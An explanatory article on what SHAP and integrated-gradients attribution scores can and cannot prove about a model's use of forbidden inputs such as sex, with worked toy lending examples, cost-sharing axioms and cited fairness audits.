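# What feature attribution can and cannot certify about a model's use of forbidden information

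## What does it mean to say that a model does not use something?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. A model in this sense is a function that takes in values, called inputs or features, and returns a number, called the output. A lender's model takes an applicant's income, debts and payment record and returns a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. A model for chest X-rays takes the brightness of about fifty thousand pixels and returns a probability of pneumonia. A training procedure fits the function to past cases. Nobody writes its rules down, and even its builders often can't tell by inspecting it what a particular output depends on.

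An attribution method gives each input a number, called an attribution score, meant to measure how much that input contributed to one output. For a refused loan, the scores might be −0.15 for debts, +0.05 for income and 0 for sex. The best-known methods are SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory, and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case.

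Where law, policy or good practice forbids an input such as sex, people sometimes take an attribution score of zero as proof that the model does not use it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical-trial analysis in which researchers took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. Whether a zero shows that a model does not use an input depends first on what "does not use" means. The phrase has at least four meanings, and a model can satisfy one and violate another.

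### A lender, a hiring tool and an X-ray

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. According to the report, the lender, Goldman Sachs, had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of its model, and data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants showed similar outcomes for women and men with equivalent credit characteristics. The report also warned that income, assets and credit history often reflect a long history of racial and gender discrimination, so a lender whose model uses only these inputs, and not race or sex, can still carry some of that discrimination into its decisions.

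Hiring tools raise the same issue with ethnicity, which a résumé rarely states but a name may suggest. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 language models screen fictitious candidates for real job postings. The candidates came in 24,024 pairs, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, said yes to the White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Models from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or a gap the other way, of up to 3.01 points. But each of those newer models, including the ones with no significant gap, still gave the two candidates different answers in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3 percent. A gap near zero can therefore sit on top of hundreds of decisions that turned on the name. (Whether they turned on ethnicity is harder to say, since any two names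 differ in other ways as well.)

An image can contain the forbidden information even when the model has no separate input for it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of one system's images and 1.2 percent of the other's. Because the rates differed so much, ranking patients by hospital system alone reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random sick patient is ranked above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.) A network could tell the two systems apart almost without error, in part from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The pneumonia network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems but only 0.815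 on images from a third system.

### A lending model with two inputs

The distinctions are easier to check by hand in a much smaller model with two yes/no inputs. Input *a* is 1 if the applicant belongs to a protected group, and *b* is 1 if the applicant has a long credit file. The model returns a score *f*(*a*, *b*), and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.6.

| Group member (*a*) | Long credit file (*b*) | Score *f*(*a*, *b*) | Decision |
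|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | refuse |

An applicant who belongs to the group and has a long file scores 0.5, and the lender refuses. Had the same applicant not belonged to the group, the score would have been 0.7 and the lender would have approved. For people with short files, membership instead raises the score from 0.4 to 0.6. It would be odd to say that this model does not use *a*, whatever one thinks "use" means.

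### Four meanings of non-use

Someone who says that a model does not use a forbidden input or concept may be claiming any of the following:

- *No dependence anywhere*: for every setting of the other inputs, changing the forbidden input alone leaves the output as it was.
- *No dependence in the population*: the same, but only over combinations of values that occur among real cases.
- *No information*: the output carries no information about the forbidden attribute, not even through proxies, meaning permitted inputs that are related to it.
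- *No internal role*: nothing inside the model's computation that represents the forbidden concept has a causal effect on the output.

No dependence anywhere is the easiest sense to define. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, call an input *x* influential if there are two values *x*₁ and *x*₂, and some setting *y* of the other inputs, for which *f*(*x*₁, *y*) ≠ *f*(*x*₂, *y*). One such pair refutes the claim that the model does not use *x*, however rare or strange the setting. In the lending model, *f*(0, 1) = 0.7 and *f*(1, 1) = 0.5 are such a pair. Experimenters can sometimes produce one with images too. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports an experiment in which researchers swapped only the left/right markers between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. The predicted odds of disease moved with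 the marker, and they changed more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

Whether "strange" settings matter depends on the population a claim covers. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) defines a feature as safe to discard over a stated set of cases if any two cases in the set that agree on all the other features have the same output. The set can be the data support, which holds the combinations that actually occur, or the extended support, which lets each input take its observed values independently of the others and so also contains combinations nobody has seen yet.

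The choice of support can change whether *a* counts as discardable. Suppose that every group member who has applied so far had a short file and every non-member a long one. Only two rows of the table then occur, with scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and the lender approves everybody. No two applicants with the same kind of file differ in membership, so the condition holds trivially and *a* is discardable over the data support. It is not discardable over the extended support, because a group member with a long file would score 0.5 and be refused. A claim about the current population can therefore become false when the population changes. In this example, it is true only because no group member with a long file has applied yet.

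Both claims about dependence concern what happens when *a* changes and all else stays fixed, not who gets the loans. Imagine a different lender whose model returns 0.4 for every short file and 0.7 for every long one, so that its output does not depend on *a* at any input. Suppose 100 group members and 100 non-members apply, and 20 of the members and 80 of the non-members have long files. The lender approves the applicants with long files, so 20 members and 80 non-members get loans. The output therefore carries information about *a*, even though the model ignores it. Someone who knows only that an applicant got a loan can guess "non-member" and be right four times in five, compared with half the time without that knowledge.

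Models commonly receive information about a protected attribute that is not among their inputs. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Raghavan and colleagues, which showed that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when vendors leave protected attributes out. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) includes a hiring simulation in which work experience grows with age at a different rate for each gender, so a model that receives only experience still receives some information about gender. Hansen and Loftus point out that explanation methods which work only from inputs and outputs show relationships with explicit inputs, and can therefore miss discrimination through a proxy. Tests for the explicit use of an attribute have the same limit, according to *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), because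 they require the attribute to be an input.

A decision can also depend on membership without carrying any information about it. If half of each group has a long file, the lender in the table approves the members with short files and the non-members with long ones, which is 50 percent of each group. Approval then carries no information about membership, yet changing only an applicant's membership would reverse the decision for every applicant. The raw score reveals membership completely, since only members get 0.5 or 0.6 and only non-members get 0.4 or 0.7. So anyone who claims that the model's output carries no information about membership has to specify whether they mean the score or the decision.

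The requirement that forbidden information play no internal role matters most when that information is a concept rather than a column in a table. Datta and colleagues give the example of a retailer that advertises baby products. The retailer's program sends advertisements to customers whose purchases indicate pregnancy. To hide the pattern, it also sends them to customers who are not pregnant but rarely look at advertising. The output then carries no information about pregnancy, but a step inside the program that effectively detects pregnancy still influences who gets the advertisements. Datta and colleagues count this as use because an intermediate computation is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output.

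Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use depends on how a program is written, because they proved that no definition based only on what a program computes can meet four natural requirements at once. Two programs with identical outputs for every input can therefore get different verdicts. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, call a property testable if any two models with identical outputs for every input must either both have it or both lack it. They proved that sensitivity to an input is testable. An internal role, as Datta and colleagues define it, is not testable, so an auditor who can only submit cases and read the outputs cannot determine whether one exists, however many cases they submit.

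Finding a concept inside a model does not show that the model uses it. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) could predict a patient's sex from the internal representations of image models with an AUC of 0.942. They then subtracted the part of each representation that a linear formula could predict from the patient's sex, and retrained the diagnostic classifiers on the rest. Diagnostic AUC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict from the representations, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.018. By this measure, the classifiers made almost no use of sex, even though it was clearly present in the representations. However, the measure is statistical, not causal, and a small neural network could still recover sex from what remained. The result is therefore good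 evidence that presence and use differ, but weaker evidence that sex played no part.

### Detecting use and certifying its absence

One example is enough to show that a model uses an input, but showing that it doesn't requires ruling out dependence in every case in the chosen set. For the two-input lending model, an auditor can do this by looking at all four rows. With 30 yes/no inputs besides the forbidden one, there are more than a billion pairs to compare.

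A test raises a *false alarm* if it reports use where there is none, and it *misses* if it reports no use where there is some. A test that almost never raises false alarms is a good detector even if it misses a lot, because a positive result is strong evidence of use. To *certify* non-use, a test must limit misses: if the model had used the information, the result would have come out differently, with certainty or with a stated probability.

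Suppose a test catches 90 percent of the models that depend on a forbidden input and never flags one that doesn't. An auditor applies it to 1,000 models, of which 500 are dependent. The test correctly flags 450 and passes the other 550. Of those 550, 50 are dependent, so about one pass in eleven is wrong. This rate is optimistic because it treats the models as a random draw. A developer who knows the test and has some freedom in choosing the model can submit one of the 50 dependent models that pass. This is a reason to judge a test by its worst case, as Bilodeau and colleagues do, using its error rate on the least favourable model in the class under consideration.

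Attribution methods have detected features that a model relies on, but they have also produced misses and false alarms. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) used one to examine why a medical image model treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar. The scores highlighted printed annotations that appeared in both images, and the researchers did not have to suspect the text beforehand. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanation methods on models trained to rely on planted artefacts, so the right answer was known. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially when the artefact was as unobtrusive as a blurred background. Attribution also highlighted planted artefacts in models that did not rely on them.

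Certification with a stated probability is possible in principle, and the simplest version requires no attribution. Yadav and colleagues describe an auditor who draws random pairs of cases that differ only in the forbidden input and checks whether the model gives them different outputs. If at least 1 percent of all such pairs get different outputs, 299 random pairs will expose at least one of them with 95 percent probability. An auditor who sees no difference in 299 pairs can therefore say that dependence on that scale would very probably have shown up. The guarantee does not cover dependence rarer than the chosen threshold. If only one pair in a million gets different outputs, 299 pairs have about a 0.03 percent chance of exposing the dependence.

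Whether a test result is an error also depends on which of the four claims we are testing. Comparing approval rates between groups is a sensible way to look for information in a lender's decisions. As a test of dependence, it misses the lending model in the table when half of each group has a long file, because the rates are then equal. It also wrongly flags the lender who ignores *a* and approves 80 non-members and 20 members. The rates are correct in both cases, but they are evidence about information rather than dependence.

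## Where do attribution scores come from, and what do their axioms promise?

Attribution scores come from methods for dividing a shared cost. When several users share something such as a pipeline or a postal network, someone has to decide how much each user pays. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, and two of their solutions became the formulas behind SHAP and integrated gradients, with a model's output in place of the cost. The rule that an unused input scores zero comes from the same literature, where it was a rule about charging users fairly.

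### Splitting a bill

Suppose two farms want water from one reservoir. A pipe to the near farm costs 60. A pipe to the far farm costs 100 and passes the near farm, so serving both also costs 100. The near farmer could argue for paying nothing, since the far farm needs the whole pipe anyway. The far farmer could reply that a pipe to the near farm alone would have cost 60.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution now known as the Shapley value. The users join one at a time, and each pays the cost it adds. If the near farm joins first, it pays 60 and the far farm pays the remaining 40. If the far farm joins first, it pays 100 and the near farm pays nothing. Each farm's Shapley value is its average payment over the two orders, which is 30 for the near farm and 70 for the far one. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value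 as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

For *n* users, let *v*(*S*) be the cost of serving only the group *S*, with *v* = 0 for the empty group. The Shapley value of user *i* is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not include *i*. The second bracket is the cost that *i* adds on joining *S*. The first is the fraction of all *n*! orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*: there are |*S*|! ways to arrange them, and (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ways to arrange the users who come after.

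Shapley showed that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- *Completeness*, which economists call efficiency: the shares add up to the bill, Σφᵢ(*v*) = *v*(*N*), where *N* is the group of all users.
- *Dummy*: a user who never adds any cost pays nothing. If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S*) for every *S*, then φᵢ(*v*) = 0.
- *Symmetry*: users who always add the same cost pay the same. If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) for every *S* that contains neither, then φᵢ(*v*) = φⱼ(*v*).
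- *Additivity*: splitting two bills separately gives the same shares as splitting their sum, φᵢ(*v* + *w*) = φᵢ(*v*) + φᵢ(*w*).

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) outlines the proof, which breaks the cost into pieces that the axioms allow to be split in only one way. Each piece is a fixed charge that applies only when all members of a particular group are present. By Dummy, users outside the group pay none of it, and by symmetry and completeness, its members split it equally. By additivity, each user's total share is the sum of its shares of the pieces. The pipe's cost is the sum of a charge of 60 when the near farm is present, a charge of 100 when the far farm is present, and a rebate of 60 when both are. The farms split the rebate equally, so the near farm pays 60 − 30 = 30 and the far farm pays 100 − 30 = 70.

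Dummy expresses a view about fairness. In *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, Moulin and Vohra (2003) explain it as no cross-subsidy, meaning that nobody should pay for costs they are not responsible for. Another reasonable principle is that equal demands should cost the same, however much it costs to serve each one. Postal services use both principles, since a letter to a remote village costs the sender as much as a letter across town, but a letter abroad costs more. Moulin and Vohra note that the two principles are incompatible. If everybody pays in proportion to the quantity they ask for, a user whose service is free to provide must still pay.

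### Users who ask for different amounts

In the pipe example a farm is either connected or not, but users often ask for amounts. Let *x*ᵢ be user *i*'s demand and *C*(*x*) the cost of meeting all the demands together. Cost-sharing theory usually assumes that *C* is zero when nobody wants anything and never falls when somebody wants more. It also requires that no share be negative.

One way to split such a bill is to start with every demand at zero and raise the demands step by step to their final levels. At each step, the user whose demand rose pays any increase in cost. The order of the steps is called a path, and different paths give different shares. Wang (1999) proved that, for demands in whole units, the methods that satisfy both additivity and Dummy are exactly the weighted averages of these path methods.

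Moulin and Vohra's generalisation helps show what Dummy contributes. With additivity alone, a method can still be a weighted average of step-by-step schemes, but the person who pays for a step need not be the one whose demand rose. Suppose that Ann pays whenever Bob's demand goes from 2 to 3. If the cost depends only on Bob's demand and jumps at exactly that step, Ann pays for the jump even though she adds nothing to the cost, which violates Dummy. Dummy therefore requires the person whose demand rises at a step to pay for it.

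Two averages over paths matter for machine learning. The *Shapley-Shubik* method, as Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, describes it, applies the Shapley formula to stand-alone costs: *v*(*S*) is the cost when the members of *S* have their full demands and everyone else has none. Each path raises one user's demand from zero to its full level in a single step, then the next user's, and the method averages over all *n*! orders. The *Aumann-Shapley* method raises all demands together, in proportion, and adds up each user's marginal cost on the way:

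share of user i = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂xᵢ (t·x) dt.

Here *t* runs from 0, where nobody has anything, to 1, where everybody has their full demand.

Both methods satisfy additivity and Dummy, so choosing between them takes further axioms. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) considers four. *Scale invariance* requires that shares not depend on the units of measurement. *Demand monotonicity* requires that a user who asks for more never pay less. *Average pricing* requires that everyone pay the same average price per unit when the goods are interchangeable. The fourth axiom caps each share, again for interchangeable goods. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity lead to averages over orders of joining, of which Shapley-Shubik is the symmetric case. Scale invariance and average pricing lead to Aumann-Shapley. Demand monotonicity and the cap lead to a third method,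 serial cost sharing. Friedman and Moulin proved that no other combination of the four is compatible with additivity and Dummy, so a method that satisfies both demand monotonicity and average pricing must violate additivity or Dummy.

### From bills to models

To explain a model's output, attribution methods replace the users with the inputs and the cost with the output *f*(*x*). They replace a demand of zero with a *baseline* *x*′, a set of reference values that stand in for absent inputs. For an image the baseline is often a black picture, and for a loan applicant it might be a typical approved customer. The scores then divide the difference between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′) among the inputs.

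Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, worked out the correspondence. *Baseline Shapley* is the model version of Shapley-Shubik. It uses the Shapley formula with *v*(*S*) = *f*(*x*_S; *x*′ elsewhere), which means that the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. *Integrated gradients* is the model version of Aumann-Shapley. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced it with the formula

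IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to avoid a weakness of the plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. If a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the path from 0 to 2 and gives the input the full score of 1.

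The two methods are closely related, though their formulas look different. Sundararajan and Najmi divide the change in each input into *m* small steps and treat every step as a separate player. As *m* grows, the path traced by a random order of joining approaches the straight line from baseline to case, and for a smooth model the total Shapley value of an input's steps approaches its integrated gradients score. The main practical difference is the amount of computation. Integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, whereas the Shapley value averages over all possible orders, and a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 factorial of them. Integrated gradients also requires a model with gradients, which rules out the decision-tree models common in lending.

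The table gives the axioms in their version for models. As before, φᵢ is the score of input *i*.

| Axiom | Requirement | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Σφᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) | yes | yes |
| Dummy | If changing input *i* alone never changes *f*, then φᵢ = 0 | yes | yes |
| Linearity | φᵢ(α*f* + β*g*) = αφᵢ(*f*) + βφᵢ(*g*) | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | If swapping inputs *i* and *j* never changes *f*, and *x*ᵢ = *x*ⱼ and *x*ᵢ′ = *x*ⱼ′, then φᵢ = φⱼ | yes | yes |
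| Affine scale invariance | Replacing *x*ᵢ by *cx*ᵢ + *d* (as from Celsius to Fahrenheit), and adjusting *f* and *x*′ to match, leaves every φ as it was | yes | yes |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If *f* never falls as inputs move from *x*′ towards *x*, then every φᵢ ≥ 0 | yes | yes |
| Demand monotonicity | If *f* never falls as *x*ᵢ rises, then raising *x*ᵢ never lowers φᵢ | yes | no |
| Proportionality | If *f* depends only on the sum of the inputs and *x*′ = 0, then φᵢ = *c* × *x*ᵢ for some constant *c* | no | yes |

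Sundararajan and Najmi used Friedman and Moulin's results to argue that baseline Shapley and integrated gradients are each the only method that satisfies a particular set of axioms. Both sets contain linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance and symmetry. The set for baseline Shapley also includes demand monotonicity, and the set for integrated gradients also includes proportionality.

These proofs had a gap, because cost-sharing assumes that cost never falls as demand rises, while a model's output can fall as an input rises. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, found that several uniqueness claims fail for this reason, including the original one for path methods. One of their counterexamples uses the model *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ with baseline (0, 0) and case (1, 0). The method follows a path that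 raises *x*₂ to 1, then raises *x*₁ to 1, and finally returns *x*₂ to 0. The output rises by 1 when *x*₁ moves and falls by 1 when *x*₂ returns, so *x*₁ scores 1 and *x*₂ scores −1. The model's output never falls as either input rises, so no cost-sharing method could give a negative score here. This method does, even though it satisfies completeness, linearity and Dummy.

Lundstrom and colleagues closed the gap by adding non-decreasing positivity, the sixth row of the table. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, Dummy and this axiom are exactly the averages over paths on which every input moves only from its baseline value towards its actual value. This result is the counterpart of Wang's theorem. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) later proved repaired uniqueness theorems for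 integrated gradients, one of which assumes completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.

Such a score can inform an auditor only about the model's behavior inside the box that has the baseline at one corner and the case at the opposite one, because the paths all stay inside that box. If an applicant and the baseline have the same value for an input, the box has no width in that direction, and the input scores zero whatever the model does with it.

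Both methods also give the same scores to any two programs that always return the same outputs, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. So, like any test based on outputs alone, they can't show whether a program uses a forbidden concept internally.

### Two good methods, one zero

Methods that share this many axioms can still disagree on which inputs score zero, as a two-input example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows. The model returns the smaller input, *f* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂). The case is (5, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the scores must add up to 1.

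On the straight line from (0, 0) to (5, 1), *x*₁ is always five times *x*₂. So *x*₂ is the smaller input all the way, and a small change in *x*₁ doesn't change the output. Integrated gradients therefore gives 0 to *x*₁ and 1 to *x*₂.

Baseline Shapley uses the two orders of joining. If *x*₁ goes first, the output stays at min(5, 0) = 0, and it rises to 1 when *x*₂ joins. If *x*₂ goes first, the output stays at min(0, 1) = 0, and it rises to 1 when *x*₁ joins. Each input adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each scores 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for baseline Shapley. That must be a slip, since the minimum never falls when an input rises and so no increment can be negative. Sundararajan and colleagues had already worked a similar case correctly, with 0.5 for each input.)

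The model uses *x*₁ under the definition of dependence, because lowering *x*₁ from 5 to 0 while *x*₂ stays at 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients therefore assigns zero attribution to an input the model depends on, even though the calculation is correct and the method satisfies all its axioms.

Integrated gradients fails demand monotonicity here. If *x*₁ were 0.5 instead of 5, it would be the smaller input all along the line and would get the whole output of 0.5. Raising *x*₁ to 5 raises the output but lowers the score of *x*₁ to 0. Under baseline Shapley, that score rises from 0.25 to 0.5, as the axiom requires. But baseline Shapley has a different defect, which Sundararajan and Najmi show with the cube of the sum, (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³, for the same case and baseline. Integrated gradients splits the output of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs 5 and 1. Baseline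 Shapley gives 170 and 46, even though the model treats a unit of either input the same way. Which defect is worse probably depends on the purpose, and neither axiom was chosen for detecting forbidden inputs.

### Dummy runs one way

The Dummy axiom is an if-then statement:

if *f* does not depend on input *i*, then φᵢ = 0.

Every if-then statement implies its contrapositive, which here is:

if φᵢ ≠ 0, then *f* depends on input *i*.

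So a nonzero score is proof of dependence, provided that the score is exact and the method satisfies Dummy with respect to the model itself. With baseline Shapley, the proof even comes with an example. A nonzero average needs at least one nonzero increment, and each increment compares two outputs for cases that differ only in input *i*. The auditor can list these pairs and show the lender one for which the outputs differ. (One or both of the cases may mix the applicant's values with the baseline's in a way that no real applicant does. The pair then refutes the claim of no dependence anywhere, but possibly not the narrower claim about the population.)

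An input that the model ignores can score zero even when the scores are estimated rather than computed exactly. Many programs estimate Shapley values by averaging over a random sample of orders. Every increment for an ignored input is zero, so its average over any sample is zero too. Other estimators fit all the scores at once, and some of these can return a small nonzero score for an ignored input.

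The other condition rules out some popular methods. Shapley's theorem applies to the group values *v*, but someone has to choose how to compute *v* from the model. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) compares four ways on a toy model that recommends hiring only men who are good lifters. For the same successful applicant, the score for being male was 0.028, 0.050, 0.075 or 0.375, although all four methods compute Shapley values. If a method fills in absent inputs with values that are typical given the present ones, an input can change *v* without affecting *f*, so a nonzero score no longer proves that *f* depends on that input.

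A zero proves non-use only if the converse holds: if φᵢ = 0, then *f* does not depend on input *i*. No axiom in the table states this, and the example of the minimum shows that it does not follow from them. *Null importance* (2026) makes the same point about Shapley values in general, calling the axiom "a uni-directional statement".

A much weaker version of the converse does hold. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if the case and the baseline differ in only one input and have different outputs, that input must get a nonzero score. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both satisfy this, because all the other inputs score zero and the scores must add up to the difference between the outputs. This is little help to an auditor, who could get the same information by comparing the two outputs directly.

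### Why zero means more on a bill

The converse may seem natural because, for bills, it is nearly true. By Wang's theorem, a user's share is a weighted average of cost increments:

share of user i = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_KΔ_K.

Each increment Δ is the amount by which the cost rises when user *i*'s demand rises, and the weights *w* are positive. Costs never fall as demand rises, so no increment is negative, and the weighted sum can be zero only if every increment is zero. A user who pays nothing therefore added nothing to the cost at any step the method includes.

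Under Shapley-Shubik, a zero share for user *i* means that *i*'s full demand adds no cost to any group of other users, because every such group comes before *i* in some order. Smaller demands can't add any cost either, because the cost would then have to fall as *i*'s demand rose to its full level.

But "nearly" is needed, because Shapley-Shubik leaves some steps out. Suppose firm A sends one pallet to a port and firm B sends two. The firms already own a van that holds one pallet, but two or more require a lorry at a price of 1. A needs no lorry on its own, and if B joins first, the lorry is already needed, so Shapley-Shubik charges A nothing. Yet if B had sent only one pallet, adding A's would have made the lorry necessary. A method that loads the pallets one at a time, in every possible order, would include that step. It occurs in one of the three orders (B, A, B), so A would pay 1/3. Shapley-Shubik,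 which averages over the orders in which whole firms join, gives the zero here, whereas in the example of the minimum only the straight-path method did.

For a model, even the steps that do enter the average may hide dependence, because they can be negative. Sundararajan and Najmi's Theorem 4.1 makes the difference from a bill precise. (It needs non-decreasing positivity as an extra condition, as Lundstrom and colleagues showed, and both methods satisfy that.) First, shift and flip the inputs so that the baseline is zero and the case has no negative values, which leaves the scores unchanged by affine scale invariance. Next, choose a number *c* at least as large as the steepest fall of the model in any input, and let *f*₂ be *c* times the sum of the inputs. The function *f*₁ = *f* + *f*₂ then never falls, because the added slope outweighs every fall in *f*. Both *f*₁ and *f*₂ behave like costs,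 and by linearity

φᵢ(f) = φᵢ(f₁) − φᵢ(f₂).

A model's score is therefore one cost share minus another. Both shares are zero or more, but the score is zero whenever they are equal, however large they are. With several inputs, a rise when the inputs join in one order can offset a fall when they join in another, as happens in the two-input lending model.

Even a model with a single input can produce a zero in this way. Suppose a hiring model rates applicants on age alone, with *z* = 0 for age 20 and *z* = 1 for age 70, and returns *f*(*z*) = 4*z*(1 − *z*). The rating is 0 at age 20, rises to 1 at age 45 and falls back to 0 at age 70. The steepest fall has a slope of −4, so *f*₂ = 4*z* and *f*₁ = 8*z* − 4*z*². For a 70-year-old with a 20-year-old as the baseline, both cost shares are 4, so the score for age is 4 − 4 = 0, even though the model uses nothing else. Any method that satisfies completeness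 must also give age a score of zero, because the two outputs are equal and age is the only input.

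## Does a score of zero for one decision show that the input was not used?

No, an input can change a decision and still score zero. In the two-input lending model, the lender refuses a group member with a long credit file (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) at 0.5 but would have approved the same applicant at 0.7 as a non-member. If the baseline is a non-member with a short file (*a* = 0, *b* = 0), whose output is 0.4, baseline Shapley gives group membership a score of exactly zero.

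### How the zero arises

Each score is the average of two changes, one for each order in which the inputs can switch to the applicant's values.

| Order | Change when *a* switches | Change when *b* switches |
|---|---|---|
| *a* first | 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 |
| *b* first | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 | 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 |
| Average | 0 | +0.1 |

When *b* switches first, the step for *a* compares a member and a non-member who both have long files. The refused applicant would want to see this comparison, in which membership lowers the output by 0.2. When *a* switches first, the step compares a member and a non-member who both have short files, unlike the applicant, and membership raises the output by 0.2. The formula gives each comparison a weight of one half, so it offsets the applicant's penalty with a bonus that only people with short files get.

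The calculation contains no mistake. The scores add up to 0.1, the difference between 0.5 and 0.4, as completeness requires. Integrated gradients gives the same answer if we extend the table to values between 0 and 1 with the simplest formula that fits it,

f(a, b) = 0.4 + 0.2a + 0.3b − 0.4ab.

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal *t*, and the slope with respect to *a* is 0.2 − 0.4*t*. This slope is positive up to the halfway point and negative after it, and the two halves cancel.

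The last term of the formula, −0.4*ab*, is an *interaction*, a part of the output that appears only when both inputs are present. The Shapley value splits it equally between them, so *a* gets 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes SHAP interaction values, which list interactions separately from main effects. For this applicant, the main effect of *a* would be +0.2 and its interaction with *b* would be −0.2, making it clear that the model used *a*.

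With three inputs, though, interaction values can cancel too. Suppose switching *a* adds 1 to the output when neither or both of the other inputs have switched, and subtracts 2 when exactly one has. Then the score of *a*, its main effect and both its interaction values are all zero. A related family of scores covers groups of up to *k* inputs. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves that these scores are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if no model in the class has interactions among more than *k* inputs.

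### Models that share the same scores

Suppose the auditor has only the applicant's output of 0.5, the baseline and the two scores. Since the scores add up to 0.1, the baseline output must be 0.4. For *a* to score zero, its two changes must be equal and opposite, so *f*(0, 1) must be exactly 0.1 higher than *f*(1, 0). But this information doesn't determine *f*(1, 0) itself, and each value it could take gives a different model with the same output and scores for this applicant. Here are three of them.

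| | Model that ignores *a* | Lending model | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *f*(1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| *f*(0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| *f*(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of membership, short file | 0 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Effect of membership, long file | 0 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Scores of *a* and *b* | 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.1 |

Only the model in the first column ignores *a*. The auditor can learn from the zero that the two effects of membership offset each other, but not how big they are.

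The number of values that SHAP scores leave undetermined grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes the scores for one case as a system of *d* equations, one per input, with 2^*d* − 1 unknowns, one for each group of inputs whose average output the formula uses. With two inputs, there are two equations for three unknowns, so one number stays free, as in the table. With 30 inputs, there are 30 equations for more than a billion unknowns.

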